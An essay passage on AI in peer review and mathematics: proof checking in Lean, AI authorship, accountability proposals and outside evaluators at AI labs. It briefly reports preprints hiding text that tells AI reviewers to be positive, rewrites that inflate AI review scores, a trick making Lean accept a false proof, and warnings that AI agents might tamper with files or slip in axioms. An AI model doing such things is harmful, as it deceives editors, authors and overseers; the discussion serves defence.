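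Senior people have a different burden, because they have to police other people's reviews. They may also have to work with an institution's own AI. An associate professor who had used AAAI's automatic summaries of reviewers' discussions said there was no way to tell the system to disregard a terrible review.

The study explains how these problems arise better than it measures them. Fourteen people from two related fields cannot represent academia, and much of the evidence about junior researchers is what interviewees expected to happen. The interviews took place in late 2025, before Elsevier and PREreview revised their rules. The study also lists August 2026 as the end date for its posts, which must be a mistake because it came out months earlier.

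More precise rules would still leave some confusion, because a reviewer may work for several publishers in a month. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review* (2026) calls for publishers, funders and ethics bodies to agree on common expectations. Chakravorti and colleagues recommend fixed principles, with practical guidance that each venue updates for every review cycle. They would also shorten disclosure to a checklist with options such as "grammar/tone", "outline" and "none", to make it easier to be honest. The checklist would probably produce more declarations than PLOS's form, but an editor would learn less from each.

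Their easiest suggestion to implement is a confidential way for reviewers to ask what a rule allows, with a guarantee that nobody will hold the question against them. PLOS already invites reviewers to email the journal office before using AI in a way they are unsure about, but its policy offers no such guarantee.

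## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

Most publishers have to trust reviewers to admit that they used AI. Mathematicians need much less trust when judging whether a proof is correct, because they can translate it into a formal language and run a proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects it. This also delegates judgement to a machine, but outsiders can inspect the program and reproduce the result.

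### How a proof checker works

A proof in a journal skips steps that an expert can fill in. A proof checker needs every step, however trivial. Lean, the checker behind the largest projects of 2026, is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. Here is a complete example:

```
theorem chain (P Q R : Prop) (h : P → Q) (k : Q → R) : P → R :=
  fun p => k (h p)
```

The first line is the statement that, for any three claims P, Q and R, if P implies Q (assumption h) and Q implies R (assumption k), then P implies R. The second line is the proof. It takes a proof p of P, uses h to turn it into a proof of Q, and uses k to turn that into a proof of R. If someone wrote h (k p) instead, Lean would reject it, because k applies only to a proof of Q and p is a proof of P.

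Lean's kernel, a small program whose code is public, checks every step of a proof. A person or an AI can find the proof by any method, including guesswork, because the kernel checks only the finished steps. When it rejects a proof, the author can see which step failed and repair it. The theorem may still be true, since the author may just have left out something obvious.

An LLM's opinion that a proof is right is much weaker evidence than a Lean check. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi describes a sensible way to use such opinions. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. Their objections save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as "a vote that settles the matter". Anyone with the file can run the Lean check, so its verdict is equally strong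 whether a professor, a crank or a company's secret model wrote the proof.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when one of them asked Wiles a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed a year and help from Richard Taylor to close it.

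In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* records that people set some priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The model was internal to Anthropic, so outsiders could not have repeated the process.

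Other mathematicians could repeat the checking. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a publicly funded project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, reports in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, that he compiled the code and ran a separate checking program on it, and everything passed. But compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's whole mathematics library, on a machine with 96 processor cores. Anthropic also gave him access to a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory, and even that could be sluggish. Not everyone has a computer that can check a proof of this size, but a university that distrusted Anthropic could rent one.

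Buzzard thought mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" about Fermat's theorem from the result, because he was already 99.9 percent sure of the proof. He was more excited about using computer checkers in refereeing. Some papers in his field rely on results that are supposedly "known to the experts", and a checker would force authors to state exactly what they had assumed.

### A mistake in the enormous theorem

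The classification of finite simple groups was a harder test of the published record. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification is a complete list of these building blocks. Its original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

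Nobody could check all of that alone, so mathematicians relied on one another, much as Hardwig's physicists did. In *Big mathematics*, the historians Remmert and Waldecker treat trust and consensus as part of the theorem's history. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) notes that mathematicians declared the proof complete in 1983, although it still had a gap. The 1,221 pages that filled the gap appeared in 2004.

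In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced that its staff and dozens of AI agents had put the whole proof into Lean in 24 days, using about 43.1 million lines. They found many errors in the published articles, mostly minor ones such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

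Huxiu dates the faulty argument to 1986. If so, referees and readers missed the error for 40 years, although they were right to believe the theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and have published the code, a map of the proof and a page of errata.

Axiom benefits from a story in which its software corrects famous mathematicians. But a sceptic can run the code, and a group theorist can look up the 1986 argument and see whether it fails. Both are in a much better position than a reviewer whom a commercial detector has flagged for using AI.

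### When a tick is not enough

A proof checker is software, and people can misuse it. In September the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean apparently accepting a tiny proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean lets users settle some claims by running compiled code instead of having the kernel work through every step. For one text-handling function, the compiled code returned a non-empty string when the formal definition gave an empty one. Combining the two results "proved" that the strings were equal, and any statement, including Fermat's theorem, can be derived from that contradiction.

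Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. The kernel was not at fault. A careful reader could have caught the trick, because Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, and this proof had an extra axiom for trusting the compiler. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

In *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project*, Testa (2026) warns that AI agents might also bypass the kernel, tamper with files or slip in new axioms. He recommends replaying the proof with independent programs as partial protection, and Anthropic used two such programs.

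### What people still have to check

Even a perfect checker establishes only that the proof proves the formal statement. Somebody has to read the statement and decide whether it is the intended theorem. Fermat's theorem is easy in this respect:

```
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ℕ means the whole numbers from zero up. If the author had typed ∃, "there exists", in place of the first ∀, the statement would be true as long as the equation had no solutions for at least one exponent. Mathematicians have known of such an exponent since the eighteenth century, and Lean would have accepted the old proof. To guard against such slips, Anthropic confirmed that its statement matched the one already in Lean's public library.

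The classification of finite simple groups (CFSG) is harder to read. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states it in a few lines of Lean, but those lines rely on definitions of every family of groups and of the 26 exceptional ones. If someone had accidentally defined "simple group" so that no group qualified, "Every finite simple group is on the list" would be true only because there were no simple groups to check, and a very short proof would pass.

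One way to test definitions is to apply them to known examples. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds many of the groups and proves that they are simple and have the expected sizes. Definitions that allowed no simple groups would fail on the first example.

People need to check only the final statement, the definitions it depends on, and the axioms, not all 43.1 million lines. A badly chosen lemma in the middle may waste time, but it can't make a false theorem pass. Testa says that people tend to notice quickly when a definition strays from its intended meaning, and that AI agents are less aware of context. The agents in the Fermat project did catch several false statements by checking one another's work. A specialist should still read the definitions behind the final statement and put their name to having done so.

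### Correct but not understood

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted four pages for human readers and 17 million lines of Lean code. The code settles whether the hypothesis is true, but most of it does little to explain why.

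In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, object to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. After someone proved a theorem, mathematicians traditionally spent years giving talks, simplifying the argument and connecting it to other work, until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will produce true-or-false answers faster than mathematicians can do this work.

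Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts, that standards of proof and understanding have always changed, and that the classification already exceeded what any one person could fully absorb. It did, but each of its articles had an author who could explain it to a colleague. On the same site, András Juhász of Oxford argues in *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand the subject, but should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. The medallists could accept most of this, since they also think AI could help people understand mathematics.

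AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, sets out the older norm that authors should understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A person can now prompt an AI for a proof without being able to do any of these things. A proof checker makes verification much easier, but it does not give that person any understanding of the proof.

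Stoyanov and Ilieva likewise require a responsible person who understands the main chain of reasoning. This seems too strict for a fully checked proof if the only question is whether the theorem is true. It is reasonable if someone wants a job or a prize for the proof, or if an editor has to decide whether its ideas deserve space in a journal.

### Who signs the proof

Mathematicians and AI companies also disagree about who should be named as author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) states that credit and responsibility belong to humans, and that human authors alone answer for correctness and for citing earlier work. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and thousands of people have signed it.

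OpenAI's paper on a geometry problem posed by Erdős lists the company as its only author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defended this by saying that the whole company had contributed and that it would be wrong to single out the people who happened to prompt the model and check the proof. Anthropic went further by announcing a paper that an unreleased research version of Claude had written on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

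Some mathematicians declined to sign the Leiden Declaration because they think an AI that produces a valid proof can deserve authorship. Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration, concedes in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that the declaration's position is a political statement and does not follow logically from what an author is.

Who is named as a paper's author does not affect whether a checked proof is correct. It matters if the paper uses an idea from someone's earlier work without credit, which Lean cannot detect, because that person needs someone to write to. A company can answer such a complaint, and Bovens's account allows a forum to hold an organisation responsible as a whole. Claude cannot answer one on its own, so a paper with Claude as the author should at least name a person who will.

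### How far the method extends

Other fields have weaker versions of the same check. If authors publish their data and code, anyone can check whether the code produces the paper's numbers. But the code may not do what the methods section describes, and invented data will give the same impressive result every time. Trail of Bits' trick worked because someone had trusted compiled code. An ordinary statistical analysis also relies on a great deal of compiled code, and it has no kernel or list of axioms to rely on instead.

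Some statistical errors can be found with arithmetic alone. If 25 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.04, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. An editor should ask about it before rejecting the paper, since perhaps only 19 people answered that question, and 66 ÷ 19 rounds to 3.47. An LLM can look for such discrepancies, and the editor and author can check any it reports themselves. An AI reviewer's objection is similarly easy to test when it comes with a counterexample or a short calculation. These checks can expose a mistake, but passing them does not show that an experiment was well designed or that its data are real.

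Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but no comparable tool exists for checking whether a result is significant. Lean would accept a proof that 1,234 + 4,321 = 5,555 just as it would accept a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A journal could define an important paper as one that receives 100 citations within five years, and anyone with the data could then check whether a paper qualified. But the data would arrive years after the journal had to decide whether to publish, and the journal would have already judged what counts as important when it chose the definition, as committees did when they adopted the impact factor.

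Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue in *Mathematics of the Future* that papers alone can no longer show how good a mathematician is, because an LLM can produce a decent result within an hour. They want hiring committees to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination. A committee could ask a candidate why a theorem matters and press them on the answer. This would take far longer than counting publications, and shy candidates might do worse than they deserve.

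## Proposals for keeping AI-assisted evaluation answerable

Most verdicts on research will never come with a proof that a computer can check, so authors depend on the procedures around the verdict. In 2026 researchers proposed new procedures for reviewers and editors, and AI companies began to let in outside inspectors. Operators can also keep better records and negotiate better contracts. Any of these measures could become mere paperwork if nobody has the time or authority to act on it.

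### A second check before a verdict counts

In October 2026 Wang and colleagues proposed "authority-constrained" peer review. They assume that some reviews will always be bad and that nobody can reliably pick them out, so they try to limit how far an unchecked review can influence a decision. They set out four principles:

- The person who writes a criticism does not decide alone how much it counts. A reviewer can object that an experiment is too small without also turning the objection into a "reject".
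- Someone else checks any judgement that could decide the outcome before it enters the final discussion.
- The judgement stays open to challenge, and the chair can narrow it, downgrade it or remove it from the reasons for the decision.
- If a poorly supported judgement did shape a decision, the record keeps both the judgement and its correction.

The second check is narrower than another full review. The checker asks whether the paper supports the criticism, whether the reviewer understood the paper, and whether the fault is serious enough to justify the weight it received. At AAAI, a senior member could reject a paper because of an AI objection that nobody had compared with the proof. This check would require someone to make that comparison.

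Wang and colleagues also describe a version that uses AI in two ways. A model writes a critique without a score, and people assess the critique before rating the paper. Separately, people write reviews, and a model looks for faults in each review and infers a rating from it. A chair sees all of this and makes the decision.

In one test, ChatGPT 5.1 read the reviewers' comments on a paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025 and inferred their scores. The reviewers had given the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10, and ChatGPT inferred 6, 8, 6 and 8. The reviewer who gave a 3 had apparently written criticism that reads more like a 6, and a chair would do well to ask why. But ChatGPT found fault with all four human reviews. When it checked its own critique, it found nothing wrong and gave the paper an 8. A chair can't learn much from its warnings if it flags every human review but never its own.

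The four people who worked from ChatGPT's critique rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. All four found this easier than ordinary reviewing. Three thought it improved their work, and one thought it made their work worse. The instructions made reading the paper optional, and two of the four didn't consult it. Neither did the area chair, who recommended rejection. Many area chairs don't consult the paper in ordinary review either, but a procedure meant to stop unsupported judgements should at least require its checkers to do so.

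That requirement would use up much of the time saved. If *F* is the time needed for a full review and *S* the time needed for a check, the reviewers' total work per paper is:

- ordinary review by four people: **4F**
- the same with a human check on each review: **4F + 4S**
- the version with AI: **2F + 2S**

If a review takes ten hours and a check takes three, the three versions take 40, 52 and 26 hours. The version with AI takes the least time, 26 hours, mainly because only two people review the paper in full. If the checkers read the paper carefully and take eight hours each, that version takes 36 hours, only four fewer than the first.

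The lasting record of poor reviews is meant to make reviewers more careful. It might make them vague instead, since a reviewer who never commits to anything can't be shown to be wrong. Someone also has to decide whether a review was poorly supported, which is hard when the dispute is about importance. Reviewers should be able to respond to an entry about them before it becomes permanent.

### Naming an owner for each judgement

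Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, argues that institutions spend too much effort asking whether a reviewer used AI. The more serious problem is a judgement shaped by AI that no person or institution is willing to take responsibility for. Detectors cannot find such judgements. Logs are not enough to identify them either, because they may show that a model raised an objection first but not whether the reviewer then checked it and came to agree.

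Ye proposes checkpoints where someone must be able to explain a judgement, endorse it, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting it. In peer review, the checkpoints could be the assessment of novelty, the identification of weaknesses and the final recommendation. Reviewers would not have to keep every prompt.

This takes very little effort, and it would make an operator that commissions official AI reviews decide in advance who answers for them. It is also easy to fake. Some reviewers were still unwilling to defend all their claims under ICML's blanket rule on responsibility, and it isn't clear that three boxes to tick would work better than one.

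A conference could help enforce the checkpoints by phoning a few reviewers at random and asking each to explain one of their objections. If ICML collected three reviews per paper and checked 2 percent of them, each senior area chair would make about six short calls. A nervous reviewer might answer poorly, so the conference should look more closely at the review before considering a penalty.

Ye also wants reviewers to be able to disclose AI use without automatically losing credit, which current disclosure rules have not achieved. A study Ye cites found that journalists in Chinese newsrooms hid their use of AI from colleagues for fear of looking lazy. If reviewers expect a conference to use its logs against them, they have a good reason to switch to a private account that the conference can't see.

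### Records and fixed versions

An audit trail stores the paper, the instructions, the model version and the output. For an appeal, it should also include what people did with that output, such as which objections the chair relied on. The text takes up hardly any space, so the main costs are protecting it and paying someone to read it. AAAI stores logs but has not described a way for authors to request them. When authors appeal, a conference could automatically give them the record for their own paper, with the reviewers' names removed.

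The operator needs the same model to run a review again. The operator can choose a dated version instead of the newest one, but a commercial provider decides how long that version stays available. Baumann and colleagues note that an AI reviewer's measured performance can change with undocumented details of its set-up. They want conferences to publish the tool's instructions, its version and how it fits into the review process.

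A fixed version of a model can still produce different reviews, so one rerun isn't enough. If an objection appears in 18 of 20 runs, it is not a chance result, though the model may be making the same mistake each time. An objection that appears in only one of 20 runs is a poor reason to reject anything unless a person has confirmed it.

### Publishing the instructions

*PEDAL* (2026) argues for publishing review prompts in a form researchers can cite, because outsiders cannot audit, reproduce or improve an AI review if they don't know what the model was asked to do. Operators worry that authors will tailor papers to the instructions, and Wang and colleagues accept that openness may make manipulation easier.

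Keeping an AI reviewer's instructions secret offers less protection than operators may think. Baumann and colleagues raised AI reviewers' scores by having a model rewrite papers, at about 25 cents per rewrite. They gave the model only the paper and an earlier AI review of it. Cruder tricks don't require knowledge of the instructions either. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, mention 18 preprints from 2025 with hidden text telling AI reviewers to be positive.

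Publication becomes riskier when the model is also open-weight, because an author can run the actual reviewer themselves. The author could produce 100 rewrites for $25, score them all and submit the best. If the scores varied randomly by about 0.3 points around their average, the best of 100 would typically score about 0.75 points above that average, even if the science were no better.

A conference can avoid most of this by publishing its instructions only after it has made its decisions. Before submissions open, it publishes a cryptographic hash of the instructions, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. Once the instructions are public, anyone can check that they match the hash. The conference then has to write new instructions for the following year, which is little extra work.

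### Open models and their limits

Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend two ways to protect unpublished papers. An operator can buy a service whose provider guarantees not to train on them, or run an open model on its own secure servers. The open model also solves the problem of disappearing versions, since a group of universities could host one for many journals and keep each version until the last appeal had closed.

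Porsdam Mann and colleagues thought the gap in ability between open and commercial models had narrowed dramatically. But it was still wide on hard physics calculations in October 2026. An author with a difficult proof may prefer to have it reviewed by a commercial model that can follow it than by an open model whose mistakes anyone can reproduce.

The choice should therefore depend on the task. An open model is probably good enough to check whether a paper includes a required statement or whether its references exist. For a proof, a conference could use the stronger commercial model but disregard any objection that lacks a quotation, counterexample or calculation that a person can check. The author can then answer the objection without rerunning the model. This rule doesn't help with verdicts on importance, for which neither kind of model has a good record.

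If every journal in a field used the same hosted model, an author could also face the same mistaken objection at each of them.

### What a contract could require

Contracts with AI companies already deal with confidentiality. According to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all guarantee business customers that they will not train on the customers' content or show it to other users. These guarantees protect a paper from leaks, but they don't help an author whose paper the model has misread.

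A university or publisher could ask for several further terms:

- The provider keeps the version used for a decision available until appeals have closed.
- It reports any change to the service during the review period.
- The customer may publish test results, including bad ones.
- An independent auditor may examine how the service handled a sample of papers.

A company has little reason to negotiate over an order as small as AAAI's. Universities and publishers would have more influence if they bought together, as libraries often do with journal subscriptions. Even then, an audit right is useful only if someone has the budget to carry out the audit. The contract also normally gives rights only to the customer, so a conference would have to write authors' access to the results into its own rules.

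### Letting outsiders in

AI companies have begun to admit independent evaluators, mainly to assess whether their models are dangerous. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access much like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its safety evidence, because some is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations.

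| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Much like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Power over reports | No veto, but can require some redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team also received company equipment and workspace. OpenAI's terms are tighter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

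NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme falls short of that promise.

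METR's reports of 5 November show how redaction works in practice. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could disclose the removals and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

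In a companion report on the pace of Anthropic's research, METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Readers could not examine that evidence, but they knew it was missing. Apollo Research has negotiated a similar right to publicly explain the limits of its work at OpenAI.

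SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no in September, a month before Anthropic's announcement. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic in print is some evidence of independence, but the objection about revocable access still holds.

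### An auditor for AI reviews

A conference would face the same difficulties on a smaller scale. The people best qualified to audit its AI reviews may well have written papers with its programme chairs, and the chairs could end an audit that was going badly. A learned society or funder could instead appoint the auditors and write the auditors' access into the rules before the first submission arrives.

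These auditors would need the operator's records more than the provider's secrets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. The same is true of peer review. Planting errors in papers can show which ones GPT-5 detects, but not whether senior committee members check its objections before relying on them.

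The auditors would therefore have to see the instructions, the logs, the human decisions and the rejected papers. They should be able to rerun reviews with changed names or affiliations, and to publish their findings without anyone's approval. A conference could reasonably redact unpublished research and reviewers' identities, but should not be able to redact an error rate to avoid embarrassment.

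This kind of work takes time. Bot Mutiny gives METR's effort at Anthropic as about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly half a working year, with no payment from the company. A conference could manage with less by checking a random sample of rejections that relied on an AI objection. If the auditors find no serious mistake in *n* cases, they can be about 95 percent confident that:

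**true error rate < 3 ÷ n**

If auditors checked a sample of 300 rejections and found no wrong decisions, that would suggest an error rate below 1 percent. At two hours each, the checks would take 600 hours and require specialists in each paper's subject. A rate just under 1 percent could mean nearly 100 wrong decisions among 10,000 such rejections, so an audit can't replace appeals.

### One author's appeal

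Suppose two human reviewers disagree about a doctoral student's paper, and the conference chair rejects it, relying on an objection from the official AI review. The objection is that the third lemma holds only if the noise in the data is bounded, and that the paper never assumes this. But the assumption is on page 4. AI reviewers often claim that something is missing when it is there. The student appeals the next day.

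| Mechanism | What the student could learn | What they could challenge | What could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second check | Whether anyone compared the objection with the paper | The check as well as the objection | The chair drops the objection and decides again |
| Named owner | Who answers for relying on it | That person's reasons | The owner defends or corrects the decision |
| Audit trail | That a model raised it, and what the chair did next | A false claim that someone had verified it | Nothing directly |
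| Fixed version and published instructions | How often the objection comes back | An objection that appeared by chance | Nothing directly |
| Open-weight model | The same, without the conference's help | The same | Nothing directly |
| Contract with audit rights | Only what the conference passes on | Nothing directly | The provider's service |
| Outside audit | Whether other authors had the same problem | A pattern of errors | Next year's rules |

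A proper second check would probably have prevented the rejection, because the checker would have found page 4. If the check failed, the named owner would have to look at page 4 and respond. If reviewers are anonymous, the student may not learn the owner's name, but the chair could pass the student's questions to the owner.

The other mechanisms mostly produce evidence, which helps only if somebody has the power to reconsider the paper in time. A conference could keep a few places open for two weeks after its decisions, or guarantee a successful appellant a place the following year. A funder would have to hold back some money, since it can't easily take back a grant it has already awarded to another applicant. Some funding applicants may also have a legal right to human review.

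Suppose the AI review had called the result "incremental" and the chair had agreed. The student has no page number to cite in response. Rerunning the model might produce the same word every time, but that would only show that the model is consistent, not that it is right. The student mainly needs the named owner here, who can be asked which earlier results make this one a small step. If the owner has a good answer, the student is still rejected but knows why.

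### The burden on unpaid reviewers

This checking could fall on people who already review without pay. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewers worldwide spent well over 100 million hours reviewing in 2020. About a tenth of reviewers do half the work. At five Elsevier journals, researchers accepted 43.6 percent of invitations to review in 2010 but only 30.9 percent in 2017. If journals demand more of each reviewer, fewer researchers may agree to review.

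Overwork would also weaken the checks. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite research linking mental load to automation bias. Even very experienced radiologists changed correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing an AI's suggestion. A tired reviewer asked to approve ten AI objections will probably approve them all.

The best answer is to check fewer judgements, and Wang and colleagues suggest giving priority to those that could decide the outcome and those that somebody has challenged. ICML rejected about 18,000 papers in 2026. If a fifth of those rejections had relied on an AI's objection and each check took an hour, the conference would have needed about 3,600 hours, or half a percent of the rough estimate of its total reviewing time. Paying checkers $50 an hour would have cost about $7 per submission. An hour is optimistic for a hard proof, but even at five hours per check, the cost would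 be small compared with what authors spend on travel to the conference.

### Starting with small trials

Porsdam Mann and colleagues conclude that conferences and journals should run carefully scoped pilots of AI review, with explicit measures of success, rather than adopt it wholesale or reject it outright. They insist on comparing AI with how human reviewers actually perform. This standard is fair, and it applies to the safeguards too. Nobody yet knows whether a second check or a named owner improves decisions, since Wang and colleagues have tried their proposal on one paper and Ye's checkpoints are still an idea.

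A good first trial would use AI to criticise reviews before using it to criticise papers. ICLR did this in 2025 in a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews. A model flagged vague comments and misunderstandings of the paper, and 27 percent of the reviewers who received this feedback revised their reviews. Assessors who did not know which reviews had been revised preferred the revised versions. Reviewers kept control of what they wrote, so a mistaken suggestion could do only limited harm.

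Baumann and colleagues would require a conference to try to manipulate an AI system and measure its false alarm rate before any of its output influences acceptance. They report that this rate can reach 35 percent for tools that look for errors in papers. They also cite a survey in which 56 percent of ICLR reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews, which is a good reason to begin with volunteers. *Position* (2025), which favours AI assistance with humans making the final judgement, calls for long-running trials across several conferences, since it may take a few years for reviewers to lose skills or for authors to learn new tricks.

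Organisers who have invested in a system may be tempted to renew the pilot each year regardless of the results. They could guard against this by announcing beforehand which results would lead them to end it. For instance, a conference might agree to stop using AI reviews if more than one in fifty of the AI's objections that it had relied on to reject papers turned out to be false.
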